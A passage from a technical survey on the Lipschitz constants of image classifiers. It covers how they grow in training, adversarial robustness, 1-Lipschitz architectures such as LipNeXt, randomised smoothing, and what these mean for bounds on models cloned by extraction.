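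The growth slows but continues for a long time. After the early phase, the lower bound for the smaller network rose roughly as the number of epochs to the power 0.46, so doubling the training time increased it by about 38%. The exponent for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 was 0.29. For ResNet-50, the exponent was 0.49 for the lower bound and 7.32 for the product bound, which correspond to a 22% rise and a nearly 20-fold rise from epoch 60 to epoch 90.

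Cross-entropy loss encourages this growth because, as noted earlier, scaling up the logits can lower it. For a correctly classified image with two classes and margin $m$, the loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-m}).$$

Lowering the cross-entropy loss on an example from 0.01 to 0.0001 requires raising the logit margin from 4.6 to 9.2. The simplest way is to double every logit, which also doubles the Lipschitz constant L. Part of the growth in L is therefore only a change of scale.

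The loss function only partly explains why the constant grows during training. Mean squared error is lowest when the network outputs 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so larger outputs don't keep reducing the loss. Khromov and Singh found slightly lower constants with this loss, but the constants still grew throughout training. An untrained network gives similar outputs for all the signals, and it has to become steeper to separate similar signals with different labels. Fitting more training data also made the networks steeper. The lower bound on the constant grew roughly as the number of training signals to the power 0.37, a factor of about 3.9 from 100 signals to 4,000.

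The constant also depends on the training method. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, led to much larger constants than plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and moved the weights further from their starting values. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, more dropout and stronger weight decay both lowered the largest slope.

Khromov and Singh also derive a bound that grows in proportion to the number of training steps, but their derivation has a gap. It shows that the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most $C$ times the diameter of the domain, whereas a Lipschitz constant has to bound the difference by $C$ times the distance between those two inputs. For example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.001 and is otherwise flat satisfies the first condition with $C=0.1$ on a domain of diameter 10, but its Lipschitz constant is at least 1,000.

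### Width, depth and label noise

In the CIFAR-10 table, the largest slope rises with width up to 10 channels and then falls. The peak is close to the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit all its training data. Khromov and Singh estimate that this threshold lies between widths 11 and 12, where the number of parameters equals the number of training images (50,000). On CIFAR-100, all their Lipschitz bounds also peaked near the threshold, as did the test loss. This pattern in the test loss is called double descent, because the loss can fall, rise and fall again as networks get wider.

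A network near the threshold has very few ways to fit every training image, so its output may have to change sharply from one image to the next. A much wider network can fit the same images in many ways, and training tends to find one of the smoother ones. In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) found the same peak in their own lower bound on L. They connect it to how sensitive the loss is to the weights at the solutions SGD finds.

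The first layer of a fully connected network shows how sensitivity to the weights and to the image are related. Suppose this layer computes $Wx+b$, and let $u$ be the gradient of one output $f$ with respect to that result. The gradient of $f$ with respect to $W$ is then $ux^\top$, and the gradient with respect to the image is $W^\top u$, so

$$\|\nabla_x f\|_2\;\le\;\frac{\|W\|_2}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_W f\|_F .$$

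If $\|W\|_2/\|x\|_2$ is moderate, an output that hardly responds to changes in the first-layer weights can't respond strongly to changes in the image either.

Depth affects L differently from width. For trained MNIST1D networks with 64 units per layer, the lower bound on L rose roughly as the square of the number of hidden layers, or about 6-fold from two layers to five. Before training, the bound fell with depth, so measurements on untrained networks can give the wrong idea of how depth affects L after training.

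Khromov and Singh also trained networks on CIFAR-10 after shuffling between 0% and 100% of the labels. For a network of fixed width, a little label noise increased the largest slope, because the network had to give different outputs to similar images. Beyond a certain amount of noise, the network could no longer memorise the labels, and the slope fell. A small L can therefore mean that a network has learned very little. For example, if the labels are unrelated to the images, a network that cannot memorise them does best by giving every image the same scores, which makes L = 0.

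Very wide networks fit even random labels relatively smoothly, but this smoothness can be harmful. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) finds that large networks confidently predict the wrong label throughout a neighbourhood of a mislabelled training image.

### Networks trained to be robust

Adversarial training trains a network to classify an image correctly under every alteration of size up to ε. If the margin at an image is $m$ and stays positive throughout the ball of radius ε, its average rate of decline from the centre to the edge must be below $m/\varepsilon$ in every direction. This limits the slope relative to the margin but not the Lipschitz constant L itself.

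Some methods penalise changes in the output more directly. TRADES, for example, does this by adding a second term to the loss, and *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) describes the term's weight as the emphasis on local Lipschitzness. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark of robust models, compares local Lipschitz constants for several CIFAR-10 networks that share a 28-layer architecture and resist $\ell_\infty$ changes of 8 grey levels. At each layer, the robust networks' constants have the same order of magnitude.

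Regularisation can lower the Lipschitz constant considerably. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) reports an estimated constant of 13.70 for an ordinary ResNeXt-34 on CIFAR-10 and 1.32 for a regularised one. Both estimates come from sampled images, so they could be too low. Xu and Sivaranjani compare certified upper bounds for two small networks, one trained with a penalty on its Jacobian. The penalised network had lower average local bounds at every radius from 1/256 to 1/2, and attacks of the same size succeeded less often against it. These upper bounds guarantee smoothness, but the networks are much smaller than a modern image classifier.

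A network trained with a Lipschitz penalty can still exceed the target constant. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalises an embedding network, which turns images into vectors for a later classification step, whenever its output changes by more than 0.032 times the change in the image. After training, 95% of sampled pairs of nearby inputs exceeded this limit on CIFAR-10, and 25% did on MNIST. The average ratio of output change to image change on CIFAR-10 was 0.081, so the network's constant there is at least 2.5 times the target.

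### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. For every token, each attention layer computes a weighted average of information from all tokens, with weights obtained by applying softmax to dot products between tokens. Khromov and Singh cite a proof by Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih that this operation has no Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs.

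Single-number tokens show why. Suppose that token $x_i$ gives token $x_j$ a weight proportional to $e^{a x_i x_j}$, where $a$ is the product of the learned query and key weights, and that the output is the weighted average of the tokens. If the three tokens are 0, $T$ and $-T$, the first token gives each of them a weight of 1/3. The slope of its output with respect to its own value is

$$\frac13+\frac{2aT^2}{3}.$$

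With $a=1$, this is 67 for $T=10$ and 6,667 for $T=100$. When the other two tokens are large, a tiny change in the first token strongly shifts its attention from one of them to the other.

The slope is finite if the tokens are bounded. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026) uses this property, treating attention as Lipschitz on a ball of limited radius. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) gives a bound for its version of attention:

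$$\max\big(1,\;\|v\|\max(\|q\|,\|k\|)\big),$$

where $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the queries, keys and values that the layer computes from the tokens. A classifier that accepts pixels only between 0 and 1 has bounded tokens, so its constant is finite.

Most vision transformers also have a finite constant on unbounded pixels, although Khromov and Singh say that vision transformers have no theoretical upper bound. Layer normalisation, which usually comes just before attention, subtracts the average of a token's entries and divides by $\sqrt{\text{variance}+\varepsilon}$, where ε is a small positive number. A token with 384 entries, as in Khromov and Singh's ImageNet transformer, then has length at most √384 ≈ 19.6 before a learned scaling and shift. Attention therefore receives only bounded tokens, on which its constant is finite. The normalisation also has a finite constant, $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.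 But multiplying the layers' constants gives a bound too large to be useful. With ε = 10⁻⁵, each normalisation has constant 316, and two in each of 12 blocks contribute a factor of about 10⁶⁰.

Tighter formulas have to account for the queries and keys. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) bounds a transformer's Jacobian norm by a product over its layers that includes value, output and feed-forward weights but no query or key weights. This product can't be a valid upper bound in general. In the three-token example with $T=1$, value and output weights of 1 and no feed-forward part, the formula gives 2 for a layer that adds its input to the attention output, but the true slope is at least 68 when $a=100$.

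Direct measurements on large vision transformers are still scarce. Khromov and Singh trained one on ImageNet and measured its slopes on 50,000 images at several stages, but for only one training run. On CIFAR-10, they found that the largest slope of vision transformers also followed the double-descent pattern as width increased. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) compares attention layers in the vision part of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that processes images and text. For each of its 24 blocks and 16 attention heads, the paper averages an upper bound on the Jacobian norm over 100 images. It omits the true norms because they take too long to compute.

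The steepness of attention at a given image depends on how each token spreads its attention. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes a local bound that contains the norm of the softmax Jacobian, which is 1/2 when a token divides its attention equally between two others and close to 0 when it attends almost entirely to one. Nair perturbed real attention scores in three vision transformers and found slopes below 1/2 throughout, as the theory requires. But these slopes cover only the softmax step, and the scores themselves can change many times more than the pixels do.

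Comparisons between vision transformers also have to account for preprocessing. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) points out that models that divide the colour channels by smaller standard deviations are more sensitive to changes measured in pixel units.

### When the deployed system is not Lipschitz

The function that a customer can query may differ from the network behind it. If the service returns only labels, that function is discontinuous at every decision boundary (see the first section). Rounding probabilities also makes it discontinuous. With four decimal places, an arbitrarily small change in the image can change a reported probability by 0.0001.

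For rounding, the assumption needs only a small correction. If every answer $g(x)$ is within η of the output of an L-Lipschitz function, then

$$\|g(x)-g(y)\|\;\le\;L\|x-y\|+2\eta .$$

When probabilities for ten classes are rounded to four decimal places, each answer is within 0.00016 of the exact probabilities in $\ell_2$, so rounding adds at most about 0.0003 to the bound. Returning only the five highest probabilities and setting the rest to zero can cause larger jumps. When the fifth and sixth classes are tied, a tiny change in the image can switch which one is returned. Each can have a probability of up to 1/6, so the answer can jump by as much as √2/6 ≈ 0.24.

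Some defences against extraction add random noise to the answers. If the noise is new for every query, the service no longer computes a fixed function, because the same image can get two different answers. The average answer is still L-Lipschitz if the noise has the same distribution for every image, and an attacker can estimate this average by repeating the query. A defender can prevent this by generating the noise from the image, so that repeated queries get identical answers. The service then computes a fixed function again, but this function is discontinuous if the noise changes abruptly between neighbouring images. If the noise never exceeds η, the corrected inequality above still holds.

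Early-exit networks can have much larger jumps. To save computation, such a network makes a first prediction partway through its layers and stops if its confidence is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the network returns an early prediction that gives "cat" a probability just over 0.9. After a tiny change to the image, that probability drops just below 0.9 and the network continues to its last layer, which might give "cat" only 0.6. The reported probability then falls by about 0.3, even if the early and final predictions are both very smooth functions of the image.

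A certificate for an early-exit network has to ensure that the same exit is used throughout the ball. If the early confidence is $q$, its Lipschitz constant is $L_q$ and the threshold is τ, the exit can't change within a distance of

$$\frac{|q-\tau|}{L_q}.$$

The ordinary margin certificate for the chosen exit applies within this distance. The distance is zero for an image exactly at the threshold, and the certificate has to cover both exits.

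The Lipschitz constant of an ensemble that averages its members' probabilities is at most the average of their constants. It can be lower if the members are steep in different directions or at different images. For example, if one member's score rises at a rate of 100 along some direction while another's falls at the same rate, their average is flat in that direction. An ensemble that instead reports the share of members voting for each class is discontinuous, because a tiny change in the image can flip one member's vote.

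## Can a classifier with a small, known constant be accurate?

Ordinary training produces networks with large Lipschitz constants, but rescaling such a network to L = 1 leaves its predictions, and therefore its accuracy, unchanged, as shown earlier. The difficulty is combining accuracy with margins large enough for a useful certified radius. Whether a network can have both depends first on how far apart the classes are.

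### How far apart are the classes?

*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) points out that if two training images are very close but have different labels, any network that fits both labels must be steep between them. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured how close differently labeled images get in four datasets. The table gives the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distances next to the perturbation size that experiments usually allow an attacker. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes.

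| Dataset | Between training images of different classes | Between a test image and a training image of another class | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels, and the Restricted ImageNet figure also leaves out a handful. In every dataset, the distance between classes is more than twice the attack size, so an attacker can't turn two images with different labels into the same image.

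The paper proves that if images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is always correct and no perturbation smaller than $r$ can fool it. Up to a change of scale, the classifier scores class $i$ by

$$f_i(x)=-\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big),$$

where $\mathcal X^{(i)}$ is the set of all images of that class. Moving an image changes each score by at most the distance moved. An image of class $y$ has score 0 for $y$ and at most $-2r$ for every other class, so a rival can catch up only after a move of at least $r$. The theorem describes these scores as locally Lipschitz, but the proof works for any pair of images, so the constant is global.

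In $\ell_2$, the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are about 2.75 apart. The construction would therefore give every training image a certified radius of about 1.37. Benchmarks for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 usually use radii between 0.14 and 0.42.

The theorem requires knowing every image that each class could contain, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. If the training images are used in place of the full classes, the construction becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the closest training image. The measured distances don't guarantee that this classifier is accurate, because a test photograph of a cat may be 0.22 or more from every training image of another class and even further from every training image of a cat.

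### Fitting any boundary with L = 1

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that 1-Lipschitz networks can represent any decision boundary. They prove that for a two-class classifier on a closed and bounded set of images, if the images of each class form a closed set, then some 1-Lipschitz function has a sign that always matches the label. Two closed sets that don't overlap within a bounded region are always a positive distance apart, so the theorem also assumes separated classes, although the boundary between them can be extremely intricate.

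A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee large margins, though. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so a constant of 1 doesn't stop a network from memorising labels unrelated to the images.

The loss function determines whether a 1-Lipschitz network favours accuracy or large margins. For a label $y$ of 1 or −1 and a score $f(x)$, the cross-entropy loss with temperature τ is

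$$\log\big(1+e^{-\tau y f(x)}\big).$$

Raising τ has the same effect on the loss as allowing a larger Lipschitz constant. For example, if two CIFAR-10 images with different labels are 2.75 apart, and a 1-Lipschitz network gives them scores of equal size and opposite sign, neither score can exceed 1.375 in absolute value. At the usual τ = 1, the loss on each image is then at least 0.225, even when both predictions are correct. Training can keep reducing the loss by enlarging the margins of easy images, even if this shrinks the margins of difficult ones. With τ = 20, the loss on these two images can fall to about 10⁻¹², and training concentrates on images that are misclassified or close to the decision boundary.

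As the temperature τ approaches zero, minimising the loss becomes equivalent to maximising the average of $yf(x)$, which is the average certified radius, counting the radius as negative for misclassified images. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be wrong on almost half of all images, even when the classes don't overlap. They attribute part of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks to the default temperature. After tuning the loss, they reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network.

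### Learning from a limited number of images

A smooth and accurate classifier may exist but be impossible to learn from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that this can happen with any number of training images by constructing a family of two-class problems, each with a classifier that is always correct, even under attack. In every problem, the sign of one input value gives the label, so a simple algorithm can learn to classify unaltered inputs perfectly. But no algorithm can learn classifiers that are right under attack more than 51% of the time, averaged over the family, because the robust classifier differs from problem to problem and the training data don't contain enough information to identify it.

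These problems are artificial, so the theorem doesn't show that photographs behave in the same way. Experiments on CIFAR-10 do suggest that generalising to new images is the main difficulty. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, an ordinary network classified 93.8% of test images correctly, and a network trained with TRADES classified 84.5% correctly. The TRADES network was right on 98.9% of its training images, so it lost most of its accuracy on images it hadn't seen. Its local Lipschitz constant, averaged over the test images, was about 13, compared with 426 for the ordinary network. (These estimates compare the $\ell_1$ change in the output with the $\ell_\infty$ change in the image and come from a search, so the true values may be higher.)

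Adding dropout helped most on SVHN. With dropout, a robust training method that mixes the ordinary and adversarial losses reached 95.2% accuracy with a local Lipschitz constant of 18, compared with 96.7% and 152 for an ordinary network with dropout. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate robust network with dropout still trailed the ordinary network by more than 7 percentage points.

Large 1-Lipschitz networks do overfit, as the results below show, although Béthune and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen margin prevents this at any network size. They derive this from the VC dimension, the largest number of images that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For 1-Lipschitz classifiers whose scores must have an absolute value of at least $m$, the VC dimension is finite and doesn't depend on the size of the network. But a volume argument shows that it exceeds 10²⁵⁰⁰ for CIFAR-sized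 images and $m=1$, so the guarantee is useless for any real dataset.

### How many parameters does smoothness need?

A network that fits noisy labels smoothly may need to be very large. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that with inputs of $d$ values, smooth fitting takes about $d$ times as many parameters as fitting alone. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) states their result as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, then, apart from constant and logarithmic factors,

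$$L\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

The theorem assumes that the data satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that every Lipschitz function is close to its average on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian data have this property. If the inputs have length about 1, the chance that an L-Lipschitz function differs from its average by a fixed amount is roughly $e^{-d/L^2}$. To fit the noise, the function must differ from its average in the right direction at $n$ inputs, and the chance of that is about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ substantially different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$. The theorem also requires that the function change smoothly with the parameters and that the parameters not be enormous.

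For a Lipschitz constant of about 1, the formula gives about 150 million parameters for CIFAR-10 and 190 billion for ImageNet at its usual image size. These aren't reliable requirements for real classifiers, since they ignore constant factors and the scale of the images, and photographs may not satisfy isoperimetry. For arbitrary distributions, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* proves only the weaker bound $\sqrt{n/p}$, which leaves open whether about as many parameters as training images would be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) also mentions a lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$ for general bounded data, but this is 1.004 for CIFAR-10 and hardly restricts L. The same paper reports that later work has extended the law from squared error to common classification losses.

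The law concerns networks that fit label noise, which an accurate classifier doesn't have to do. It also applies only to outputs of a fixed size, so it doesn't contradict the 1-Lipschitz network that memorised random labels, because that network could get every label right with very small scores.

### Layers that preserve length

A network is 1-Lipschitz by construction if every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. But if the layers shrink most signals, the network's true constant will be far below 1 and its margins will be tiny. Suppose one layer multiplies two values by 1 and 1/2, and the next multiplies them by 1/2 and 1. Each layer has spectral norm 1, but together they halve every vector. With 16 such pairs, the product bound is still 1, while the true constant is about 0.000015.

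Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss. A square matrix $W$ is orthogonal if $W^{\top}W=I$, so $\|Wv\|_2=\|v\|_2$ for every vector $v$. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound for these layers is exact at any depth.

The activation function can still shrink signals. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) showed in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that classifiers with strong Lipschitz guarantees exist, but warned that the methods then in use had theoretical and practical limitations. One limitation comes from the ReLU activation function. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that a plain stack of norm-limited ReLU layers can't represent $|x|$, whose slope has size 1 on both sides of zero.

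When every layer has norm at most 1, the network can have a slope of size 1 only if a small change in the input keeps its full length through every layer. ReLU preserves that length only if every neuron carrying part of the change is on. If the slope has size 1 over a range of inputs, these neurons must be on throughout the range, where ReLU returns its input unchanged. The network is therefore linear over the range and can't bend at zero as $|x|$ does. Scaling the layers of the earlier ReLU network for $|x|$ down to norm 1 gives $|x|/2$, which halves every certified radius.

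*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) replaces ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only rearranges the values, so it preserves the length of any small change. With groups of two, the network

$$x\;\mapsto\;\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(x,-x)\;\mapsto\;\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(|x|,-|x|)\;\mapsto\;|x|$$

computes the absolute value exactly, and both of its linear layers have norm 1. GroupSort can also reproduce ReLU, as *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes. Sorting the pair $(x,0)$ and keeping the larger value gives $\max(0,x)$.

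With suitable norm limits on the layers, GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set. But the proof limits most of the layers in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and Brau and colleagues note that it doesn't carry over directly to the $\ell_2$ setting used for certificates. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with residual connections can also approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output. One 1-Lipschitz layer of this kind is $x-2\,\mathrm{relu}(x)$, which equals $-|x|$. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent result for networks with several outputs, such as most image classifiers.

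### A decade of 1-Lipschitz networks

Brau and colleagues divide the methods for keeping L small into three groups. Methods in the earliest group add a penalty to the loss. Parseval networks, from 2017, penalise the distance between $W^{\top}W$ and the identity, which brings the weights close to orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it.

Most later methods build the constraint into the layer. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix, and a formula turns that matrix into one with norm at most 1. The Cayley method of 2021 starts from an antisymmetric matrix $A$, one for which $A^{\top}=-A$, and computes $(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)$, which is always orthogonal. For

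$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-a\\a&0\end{pmatrix},$$

the result is a rotation by $2\arctan a$, so $a=1$ gives a quarter turn. For a convolution, the method applies the formula to the small matrix at each spatial frequency, which requires a Fourier transform and its inverse whenever the layer runs. Two methods from 2022 work differently. LOT finds the orthogonal matrix closest to the unrestricted one, while AOL only rescales the weights, which is cheaper but doesn't make them exactly orthogonal. In 2025, BRONet introduced layers built from reflections.

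In the third group, the training algorithm moves only between orthogonal matrices. The main example for image classification is LipNeXt, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled up to 2 billion parameters. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results they report for networks trained without additional images. Certified accuracy is given at $\ell_2$ radii of 36/255 and 108/255, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

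| Method | Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 2022 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| LOT | 2022 | 77.1% | 64.3% | 36.3% |
| LiResNet | 2024 | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 64 million parameters | 2026 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 2026 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

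AOL is the least accurate on unaltered images but certifies the most at the larger radius. Brau and colleagues decline to rank the methods, partly because the best choice depends on the radius a user needs and the computation available. Researchers have also used 1-Lipschitz networks for tasks beyond classification, for example to label every pixel of a street scene (Massena and colleagues). Transformers have lagged behind convolutional networks because attention is steep, and Brau and colleagues know of none certified at comparable radii.

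### How LipNeXt works

LipNeXt represents an image as a grid of positions, each with a vector of channel values. If $X$ is the input to one of its blocks, the output is

$$\sigma\big(MR^{\top}S(R(X+p))+b\big).$$

$R$ and $M$ are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each position. $S$ moves some channels to neighbouring positions, σ is the activation function, and $p$ and $b$ are learned offsets. The matrices and $S$ preserve distances, the offsets cancel when we compare two inputs, and σ is 1-Lipschitz, so the whole block is 1-Lipschitz.

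Ordinary gradient descent would soon make $R$ and $M$ non-orthogonal. LipNeXt instead multiplies each matrix by a small rotation, $\exp(A)$, where $A$ is antisymmetric and derived from the gradient. Computing this exponential exactly is slow, but the steps in training are usually small enough for a short series:

$$\exp(A)\approx I+A+\tfrac12A^2 .$$

LipNeXt uses these three terms when the Frobenius norm of $A$ is below 0.05, more terms when it is between 0.05 and 1, and the exact exponential when it is 1 or more. For a rotation by an angle $a$, the three-term series stretches vectors by a factor of $\sqrt{1+a^4/4}$. LipNeXt uses this series only for angles up to about 0.035, where the stretching is at most about 0.00002% per step. These errors accumulate over thousands of steps, so LipNeXt replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch.

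The shift $S$ replaces the usual convolutions. By default, a sixteenth of the channels moves one position in each of the four directions, and the remaining three quarters do not move. Values that leave the grid on one side re-enter on the other. Hu and colleagues justify this design with a theorem that a convolution that treats each channel separately and wraps around at the edges preserves length only if its filter has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may reverse its sign.

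The theorem applies only when the filter is small compared with the image. On a ring of three pixels, for example, the filter with weights −1/3, 2/3 and 2/3 preserves length but isn't a shift. On a longer row, a filter $(a,b,c)$ that preserves length must be perpendicular to copies of itself moved by one and two pixels. The two-pixel move gives $ac=0$ and the one-pixel move gives $ab+bc=0$, so at most one weight can be nonzero. LipNeXt shifts by only one position, so the exception doesn't affect its design.

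The activation function, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. With β = 1/2, it can reproduce sorting in pairs if the neighbouring matrices supply the right rotation, because

$$\max(a,b)=\frac{a+b}{2}+\frac{|a-b|}{2},\qquad \min(a,b)=\frac{a+b}{2}-\frac{|a-b|}{2}.$$

After the last block, LipNeXt combines the positions by taking the $\ell_2$ norm of each channel over the whole grid. Averaging would also be 1-Lipschitz, but on an 8 × 8 grid its constant would be only 1/8, which would shrink the margins.

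Hu and colleagues tested these choices on CIFAR-10 with the 256-million-parameter network. Without any shift, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, because the network could no longer combine information from neighbouring positions. Shifting every channel gave 79.0%, perhaps because the network then lost information about where features had come from. The choice of activation mattered much less. Accuracy was 84.4% with sorting in pairs, 85.0% with β = 0.75 and 84.3% with β = 1.

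Larger networks did better on ImageNet. In tests on 400 of its classes, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth also helped, but certified accuracy stopped improving between 64 and 128 layers. The wider LipNeXt network has 1 billion parameters, yet it took no longer to train per epoch on the full dataset than the much smaller BRONet, partly because LipNeXt trains reliably with 16-bit numbers.

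### What does smoothness cost in accuracy?

The next table gives the highest accuracies that Hu and colleagues report on three datasets, with and without generated images in the training data. The ordinary network is from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*.

| Network | Parameters | Unaltered images | Certified at 0.14 | At 0.28 | At 0.42 | At 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | – | 93.8% | – | – | – | – |
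| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt, generated images added | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% | – |
| CIFAR-100, LipNeXt, generated images added | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for radius 0.14 | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
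| ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for radius 1 | 2 billion | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt was 8.8 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network when LipNeXt was trained without generated images, and 1.1 points less accurate when it was trained with them. The second comparison favors LipNeXt, because the ordinary network was trained without generated images and is far less accurate than the best ordinary networks. The loss of accuracy is much clearer on ImageNet. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of test images correctly, 19 points more than LipNeXt trained for a radius of 0.14 and 35 points more than LipNeXt trained for a radius of 1.

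These radii cover only small changes. A radius of 36/255 covers a change of one grey level in up to 1,296 of an image's values. That is 42% of the values in a CIFAR image, but less than 1% of those in an ImageNet image at its usual size. A radius of 1 covers a one-level change in up to 43% of an ImageNet image's values. The usual $\ell_\infty$ attack on CIFAR-10 may change every value by up to 8 levels, which can move an image by 1.74 in $\ell_2$, four times the largest CIFAR radius in the table.

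Larger networks still need enough data. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the larger LipNeXt was more accurate than the smaller one on unaltered images but had lower certified accuracy at the largest radius. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images solved the problem. On ImageNet, BRONet with generated images reached 40.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.14. LipNeXt reached 41.2% without them, but it had 23 times as many parameters.

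More training data raises certified accuracy, but with diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues report a measurement from *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. If that rate continued, raising certified accuracy from 55% to 90% would take 128 times as much data.

The certified figures also depend on correct software. Brau and colleagues describe a formal analysis that found serious errors in the original code for Leino and colleagues' training method. In one demonstration, the code certified a network on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks within that radius could fool the network. Brau and colleagues also caution that, because LipNeXt uses 16-bit numbers, its constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole program, including training.

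### Making an existing network Lipschitz with noise

A provider can also get a known constant without a special architecture. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most common class. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the network predicts a given class after the noise is added, and let $\Psi^{-1}$ be the inverse of the standard Gaussian distribution function. Brau and colleagues point out that if the noise has standard deviation $s$, then

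$$x\mapsto \Psi^{-1}(p(x))$$

is $1/s$-Lipschitz, however steep the original network is. With $s=0.5$, the constant is 2. If the two most likely classes have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the certified radius is 0.64.

The exact probabilities aren't available, so the provider has to estimate them from samples. According to Hu and colleagues, this takes thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image. The resulting certificate is also statistical, and researchers usually keep its error rate below 0.1%. A 1-Lipschitz network needs only one evaluation, and its certificate has no sampling error.

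### The clone can still be steep

A provider who accepts the loss of accuracy can therefore make the Lipschitz assumption true for the target model. However, the small constant usually applies to the logits, and the outputs that customers receive may have a larger one. In the earlier example of a 1-Lipschitz network with a margin of 0.34, softmax over two classes would give the top class a probability of only 0.58. Multiplying the logits by 20 before applying softmax would raise that probability to 0.999, but it would also raise the guaranteed upper bound on the probabilities' Lipschitz constant from 1/2 to 10.

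The provider cannot control the clone's Lipschitz constant. As shown earlier, a clone can match a smooth target at every query and still be arbitrarily steep elsewhere. An attacker could also choose a 1-Lipschitz architecture, but these are harder to train, so the attacker would have little reason to use one unless the clone also needed certificates.

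## Do the bounds say anything once measured constants are put in?

The Wasserstein bound limits the gap between a clone's expected losses on real and generated images to $2\rho LW_1$. If both models output probabilities, the gap has a limit even when L is unknown. Two probability vectors are at most 2 apart in $\ell_1$, so switching to another image changes a ρ-Lipschitz loss by at most $\rho(2+2)=4\rho$. The Wasserstein bound is therefore empty unless

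$$2\rho LW_1<4\rho,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad LW_1<2 .$$

If $W_1$ is 5, for example, L must be below 0.4. The $\ell_1$ loss requires $LW_1<1$, so L must be below 0.2.

For logits or other scores, if no two outputs of either model are more than $D$ apart, the condition becomes $LW_1<D$. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 doesn't make this easier to satisfy, because it divides both $L$ and $D$ by 1,000. Changing the pixel scale doesn't help either, because it multiplies $W_1$ by the same factor by which it divides $L$.

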